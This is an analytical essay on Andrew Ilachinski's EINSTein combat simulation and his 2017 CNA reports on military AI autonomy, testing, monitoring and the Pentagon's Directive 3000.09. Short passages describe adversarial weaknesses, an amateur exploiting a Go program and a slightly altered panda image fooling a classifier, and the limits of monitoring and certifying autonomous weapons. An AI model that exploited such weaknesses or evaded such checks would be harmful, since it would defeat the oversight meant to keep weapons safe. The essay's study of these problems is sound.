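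Klingaman and Carlton, at West Point, compared EINSTein with JANUS, an established conventional combat model. In EINSTein, they set 14 blue tanks against a similar red force, once with fixed behavior and once with behavior evolved by the genetic algorithm. They then programmed the observed movements into JANUS. Ilachinski reports that the ratios of losses differed between the programs but followed similar trends. This is only modest support for EINSTein, because JANUS took its routes from EINSTein, so the two were not independent, and because two simulations can agree and both be wrong about war.

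Another test compared the model with the military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. CNA analysts placed 12 red agents behind a low bank of earth that cut their visibility to 15 percent of normal and attacked them with 12 to 40 blue agents. The two sides kept equal fractions of their forces when blue outnumbered red by about 2.8 to 1. Fredlake and Wang considered this important evidence for the model but noted that the rule's origin is unclear.

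The result is weaker than it looks. Lanchester's equations, which EINSTein was meant to improve on, give nearly the same answer without modeling space, personalities or adaptation. If 15 percent visibility makes the attackers' fire 15 percent as effective, Lanchester's square law puts the break-even point at √(1/0.15), or about 2.6 to 1. Both answers depend heavily on the 15 percent figure, which the modelers chose.

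The primer is a better test of Ilachinski's reply because the CNA colleagues who wrote it recommend EINSTein but also report where it failed. In a 2005 study of seven small-unit scenarios, CNA analysts simulated five successfully, including patrols and ambushes. They could not make agents infiltrate an enemy position, because the agents shot at any enemy they could see and reach. They also could not reproduce an attack in which one team pins the enemy down while another goes around the side, because agents under fire did not take cover. In city scenarios, agents gave up a chase as soon as the enemy turned a corner, and walked around corners where a comrade had just died.

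In open terrain, 60 blue agents that could communicate by radio suffered higher losses than 60 that could not. Fredlake and Wang explained that communication helped blue squads find the enemy and start fights, but the agents had no rules for using it to coordinate. They dismissed the result as "known not to be true in the real world".

As with the result about sensor range, more information made a force perform worse. Ilachinski treated the sensor result as an insight, while his colleagues treated the radio result as a flaw in the model. The simulation itself provides no way to distinguish an insight from a flaw. The CNA analysts could reject the radio result only because they already knew it was wrong, and Fredlake and Wang acknowledged that judging whether a new prediction was true would remain a fundamental problem. Ilachinski's standard that results should be intuitive does not solve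 this problem, because a model held to that standard could not correct a mistaken intuition.

His reply does hold for a narrower use. The radio experiment showed what happens if soldiers use radios only to learn where the enemy is, and it showed that coordination was missing. An analyst can learn from that without believing the casualty figures, provided someone then checks the idea in an exercise or against the record of a real battle.

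By 2008 EINSTein had about 150,000 lines of code and more than 350 agent functions, and it was also becoming harder to describe as a toy. New versions gave agents memory, stamina and a "Hunker Down" state for use under fire, which addressed several of the failures in CNA's studies. Ilachinski had excused EINSTein from strict validation because he did not claim it was realistic, but each of these additions weakened that argument.

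## Military AI, autonomy and the limits of testing

In 2017 Ilachinski published two reports on weapons that might behave as unpredictably in the field as his simulated soldiers could on a screen. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* appeared in January, and *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, which expands its summary, in October. The Pentagon's fleet of unmanned aircraft had grown from 163 in 2003 to nearly 11,000 in 2013. The Pentagon had bought most of the larger ones for Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy barely contested the airspace, and now wanted more autonomous aircraft that could survive modern air defenses.

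### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, prompted the reports by beating the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a win most experts had not expected for another 15 to 20 years. Ilachinski compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions by a formula that people had written, and searched about 200 million positions per second. Looking three moves ahead would take almost 250 trillion evaluations in Go, against about two billion in chess. DeepMind instead trained two neural networks, one to recognize good moves and the other good positions, first on about 30 million moves from human games and then on several million games AlphaGo played against itself. Its programmers could not state the rules it used to choose moves.

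One of AlphaGo's moves in the second game startled Lee so much that he left the room for 15 minutes. Ilachinski wrote that the military would have entered the "Robotic Age" when a weapon stunned its operator in the same way. But the move was good. Certifying AlphaGo as a strong player would have required predicting only its results, not its moves. A weapon that surprises its operator is dangerous if the surprise is also a mistake, and Lee's defeat is not evidence that surprising moves are mistakes.

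### Automated and autonomous systems

Ilachinski defines an autonomous system as one that composes and selects its own courses of action, and it must be able to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. An automated system only carries out responses its designers prepared. A German torpedo of the Second World War that steered toward the sound of a ship was therefore autonomous only in a loose sense. Ilachinski wrote of truly autonomous systems as a future possibility.

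The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines autonomy differently. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Ilachinski thought the only existing weapon of this kind might be Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar and then attacks it. But a machine could do all that by following a fixed program, which would make it automated rather than autonomous by his own definition.

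He also rejected scales that rank a machine's autonomy from, say, 0 for full human control to 10 for full autonomy. One drone might fly itself anywhere but need a person to fire its weapon, while a ship's gun might pick its own targets but only defend the ship. A single number cannot rank them usefully, because which one is more autonomous depends on the mission, the surroundings and how work is divided with the crew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already recommended dropping such scales, but Ilachinski found no usable framework to replace them.

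### Four gaps and the 91 months

The lack of a framework is one of four gaps the reports identify. Another is that the Pentagon underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems are. A third is that engineers designed unmanned systems separately from the plans for using them, and planners tended to treat the machines as substitutes for people, with human limits built in.

The remaining gap is between the speed of military acquisition and that of commercial AI research. Ilachinski cited an average of 91 months, or 7.6 years, from the first study of alternatives for a new system to its initial operational capability, the point at which a unit can begin to use it. For information technology programs, the figure was 81 months. In about the same time, commercial researchers went from early experiments with deep learning on graphics processors, in 2009, to beating Lee Sedol at Go in 2016.

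The comparison is striking but uneven. The 91-month figure comes from a 2009 report, so it describes programs that predate the period he compared them with. It also covers the time until equipment entered service, whereas AlphaGo was a research demonstration that nobody had to maintain or defend against jamming. Ilachinski's own example of self-driving cars weakens the comparison. No entrant finished more than 5 percent of the course in a 2004 race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and he counted such cars as commercially available "a dozen or so years later". Even on his generous view of what was on sale in 2017, that took longer than 91 months.

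### The argument about testing

The central argument of both reports concerns test and evaluation, verification and validation, the procedures by which a military checks that a system meets its specification and works in use. It can be set out in five steps:

1. An autonomous system has to deal with situations that nobody foresaw.
2. It therefore behaves as a complex adaptive system, and new behavior can emerge from its dealings with its surroundings, its operators and other machines.
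3. The possible states of the system and its surroundings are too numerous to test one by one.
4. Directive 3000.09 nevertheless calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" as part of testing.
5. Existing procedures cannot provide this, so they cannot certify autonomous weapons.

By Ilachinski's definition, any autonomous system must deal with the unforeseen. But the directive also covers simpler weapons that pick targets by fixed rules. His conclusion applies fully only to machines that, by his own account, did not yet exist.

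The weakest step in the argument is the claim that autonomous systems are complex adaptive systems. Ilachinski argued that a machine must be able to learn without supervision to adapt to changing conditions. However, developers can train a neural network, freeze it and rely on it to handle new cases, as an image classifier labels photographs it has never processed. A swarm is a set of parts that adjust to one another, as is a drone together with its operator and an enemy trying to fool it, but a single drone with frozen software hardly is. Ilachinski hedged by claiming only that autonomous systems are unpredictable "to the extent that" they are complex adaptive systems.

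His argument can hold without that step, because the number of states is a problem even for frozen software. If a drone's behavior depends on just 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

But engineers also test only a sample of the possible states of an airliner's software and draw conclusions about the rest. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials suggest a rate below one in a thousand. This works only if the trials resemble actual use, and in war the enemy has a strong reason to create conditions unlike those in the trials.

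A later Go result is better evidence for this point than Lee's defeat. CNA's *All Good Things*, the description of a 2023 podcast episode, reports that the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program 14 games to one with a method that was not especially difficult. The program had a weakness that its wins against other opponents had not revealed. Image classifiers have similar weaknesses. CNA's *What is AI?* (2019), a set of panel slides with no named author, reproduces a well-known case in which slightly altering a picture of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

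The clause about emergent behavior does appear in the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It can be read as an instruction to look for unanticipated behavior, although taken literally it is paradoxical, since nobody can analyze in advance a behavior that nobody has anticipated. The directive calls for weapons to be robust enough to "minimize failures", to a standard that depends on how bad the consequences could be, but it does not require exhaustive testing. It also made a senior official responsible for priorities in developing new test methods, so the department did not assume that the existing ones were good enough.

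Another passage supports Ilachinski more than the one he quoted. It requires testers, after any change to a weapon, to identify new operating states and changes in its "state transition matrix", a table of which states can follow which. Such a table suits a machine whose states testers can list, but listing the states of a large neural network is impractical.

Ilachinski therefore showed that testing cannot establish how an autonomous weapon will behave in every situation. His stronger claim was that existing practice made no allowance for the directive's demands. That claim needs evidence about actual test programs, and the October report does not examine any.

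### Performance or understanding

Ilachinski also described a "fundamental tradeoff" in which an AI can either reach a given level of performance or be understandable to people, but not both. This was a fair description of AlphaGo, but it is too strong as a general law. On some problems, such as predicting loan defaults from a few facts about each borrower, a short list of rules can do about as well as a neural network. Understanding also comes in degrees. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, can identify some internal patterns that represent particular concepts and check what changes when they suppress them. They cannot yet fully explain how a large network reaches its decisions, so their methods can reveal particular faults but cannot rule out others.

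The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. If the tradeoff were as strict as Ilachinski described it in 2017, the best-performing AI could never meet this requirement.

### Limits, monitoring and recertification

One reply to Ilachinski is to restrict where a weapon operates. A gun that may fire only at incoming missiles near its own ship faces far fewer situations than a drone searching a city. The 2012 directive took this approach when it let human-supervised weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles under ordinary approval procedures, as long as they did not select people as targets. It also required weapons to complete their engagements within the time commanders and operators intended, or else stop or request operator input. The 2023 version extends this requirement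 to the geographic area and other operating constraints. Such limits make testing easier, but they also remove much of autonomy's appeal, and the enemy still decides what to send into the area.

Monitoring a weapon in use can catch problems that testing missed. The Department of Defense now requires it, so that officials notice when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more testing. Monitoring helps with gradual problems, but it is less reassuring when the first failure kills someone or when jamming has cut off the operator.

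Ilachinski proposed periodic recertification. He argued that no single "check the box" test could certify a machine that keeps learning, and that the interval between tests should depend on the machine's history and missions. Airlines similarly check pilots regularly throughout their careers. But if every drone in a swarm learns separately, each one may need its own test, and the repeated tests would cover as small a share of the possible states as the original ones. The 2012 directive already required new tests after changes to a system. The 2023 version also requires a new senior review if, for example, the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. There is no evidence that Ilachinski's reports influenced this change.

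A change of wording is also relevant to his argument. In 2012 the required measures had to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Since 2023 they have only had to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so against adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures. Testing a sample can, at least in principle, provide that confidence, but it could never have ensured that the weapons would work as anticipated.

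### Does the directive prohibit autonomous weapons?

In a footnote to both reports, Ilachinski wrote that Directive 3000.09 "expressly prohibits" the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons. This is wrong, because the directive allowed them subject to approval. The Department of Defense listed three uses of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that could go through ordinary approval. Any other use needed approval from two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. In urgent cases the deputy secretary could waive all the conditions of that review except the legal one.

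The mistake is understandable, because a review by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2013) described the policy as allowing only non-lethal fully autonomous systems unless senior officials waived it, which a reader could easily shorten to a prohibition. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, had already read the policy the opposite way, as presuming that the United States would go ahead and use autonomous weapons.

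The 2023 revision of the directive kept the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revision inadequate and said it "revises, but does not radically change" the earlier policy. According to Breaking Defense, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

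### The recommendations and a possible ban

The January report ends with ten recommendations for further study and the October report with twelve. Two of these recommendations come directly from Ilachinski's earlier work. He recommended using agent-based models to design swarms, because no general method existed for finding the individual rules that would produce a desired group behavior. He also wanted new testing standards to draw on how researchers in complex systems and agent-based modeling develop and accredit their models.

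The second idea is more reasonable than it looks after the dispute over EINSTein, which he had defended as a tool for exploration that did not need strict validation. Simulation suits swarms better than soldiers because a modeler has to guess the rules by which a soldier acts, whereas a robot can run the same rules that the modeler tested. The modeler can still be wrong about sensors, weather and the enemy, but no longer has to make the largest guess. A genetic algorithm like the one in EINSTein could also search for conditions in which a swarm fails, which is more useful to a tester than a search for winning tactics.

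Ilachinski also recommended a study of a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in 2015, and in December 2016 the parties to a United Nations weapons convention agreed to convene government experts on the subject. Ilachinski listed ethical questions, such as whether a machine could recognize surrender and who would answer for an unjustified killing. He wanted the study to examine the campaigners' arguments about accountability and law, and how a ban or lesser limits might constrain US missions. He takes no side in either report, and his question about US missions is consistent with that, since the study might find that a ban would constrain them only slightly.

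### The podcast and his views on AI risk

CNA opened its Center for Autonomy and AI in October 2017, with Larry Lewis as director. At an event for the center, Ilachinski praised AlphaGo Zero, a new DeepMind program that had learned Go in three days without any human games and beaten an earlier AlphaGo 100 games to none. Breaking Defense's *‘Landmark Event’ In Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quotes his prediction that AI would affect human culture more "than anything in our history", within his listeners' lifetimes or at least their children's. On testing, he said, "You can't precertify where these systems are going to go."

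AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through self-play without human data, had already made part of his October report outdated. The report described AlphaGo's success as limited to well-defined problems with large training datasets. But self-play depends on exact rules and a clear winner, which war does not have, so his recommendation to study what data military AI would need still made sense.

From 2017 to February 2023 Ilachinski hosted the podcast *AI with AI* with David Broyles, the CNA colleague who had approved both reports for publication. They covered AI research and its military uses, and had made 62 episodes by January 2019, according to the slides from that year. The last episode covered tests in which AI agents had flown a modified F-16. It also covered Pelrine's victory, which the hosts chose because the podcast had begun with AlphaGo.

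Ilachinski has expressed concern that people will lose the ability to predict and control complex AI systems and grow complacent about it. He also warned that autonomy might protect a drone from jamming while making it easier for an enemy to take it over unnoticed. He was guarded about general AI, meaning systems that match people across most tasks. He expected $1,000 to buy the raw computing power of a human brain by about 2027, but denied that anything "magical" would happen at that point. Neither report takes a position on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe, nor do the published descriptions of the final episode or of CNA's *AI Today*, an interview with both hosts. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) addressed the fear that AI will destroy the world, and judged the real military risk from this and other common concerns to be low.

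### His expectations in 2026

Ilachinski wrote that war would come to be filled with autonomous robots, and that the only questions were when and in what form. The Pentagon now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan supports his general expectation, but less than the command's name suggests, because its approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers. These could include drones that a person flies by remote control, which are not autonomous in his sense.

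He was right that slow purchasing would remain a problem. In July 2026, nine years after his reports, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* still cited a 2025 presidential order to reform it. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the defense secretary issued guidance in November to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. Ilachinski wanted both faster purchasing and more demanding tests, repeated throughout a weapon's life, but these aims conflict, and his reports do not explain how to reconcile them. The argument over rewriting Directive 3000.09 is largely about the same conflict.

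His expectation that the key technology would come from private companies also held up. He worried that the Pentagon would be too slow to adopt commercial AI, but he did not discuss disputes with companies over how the military could use it. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".
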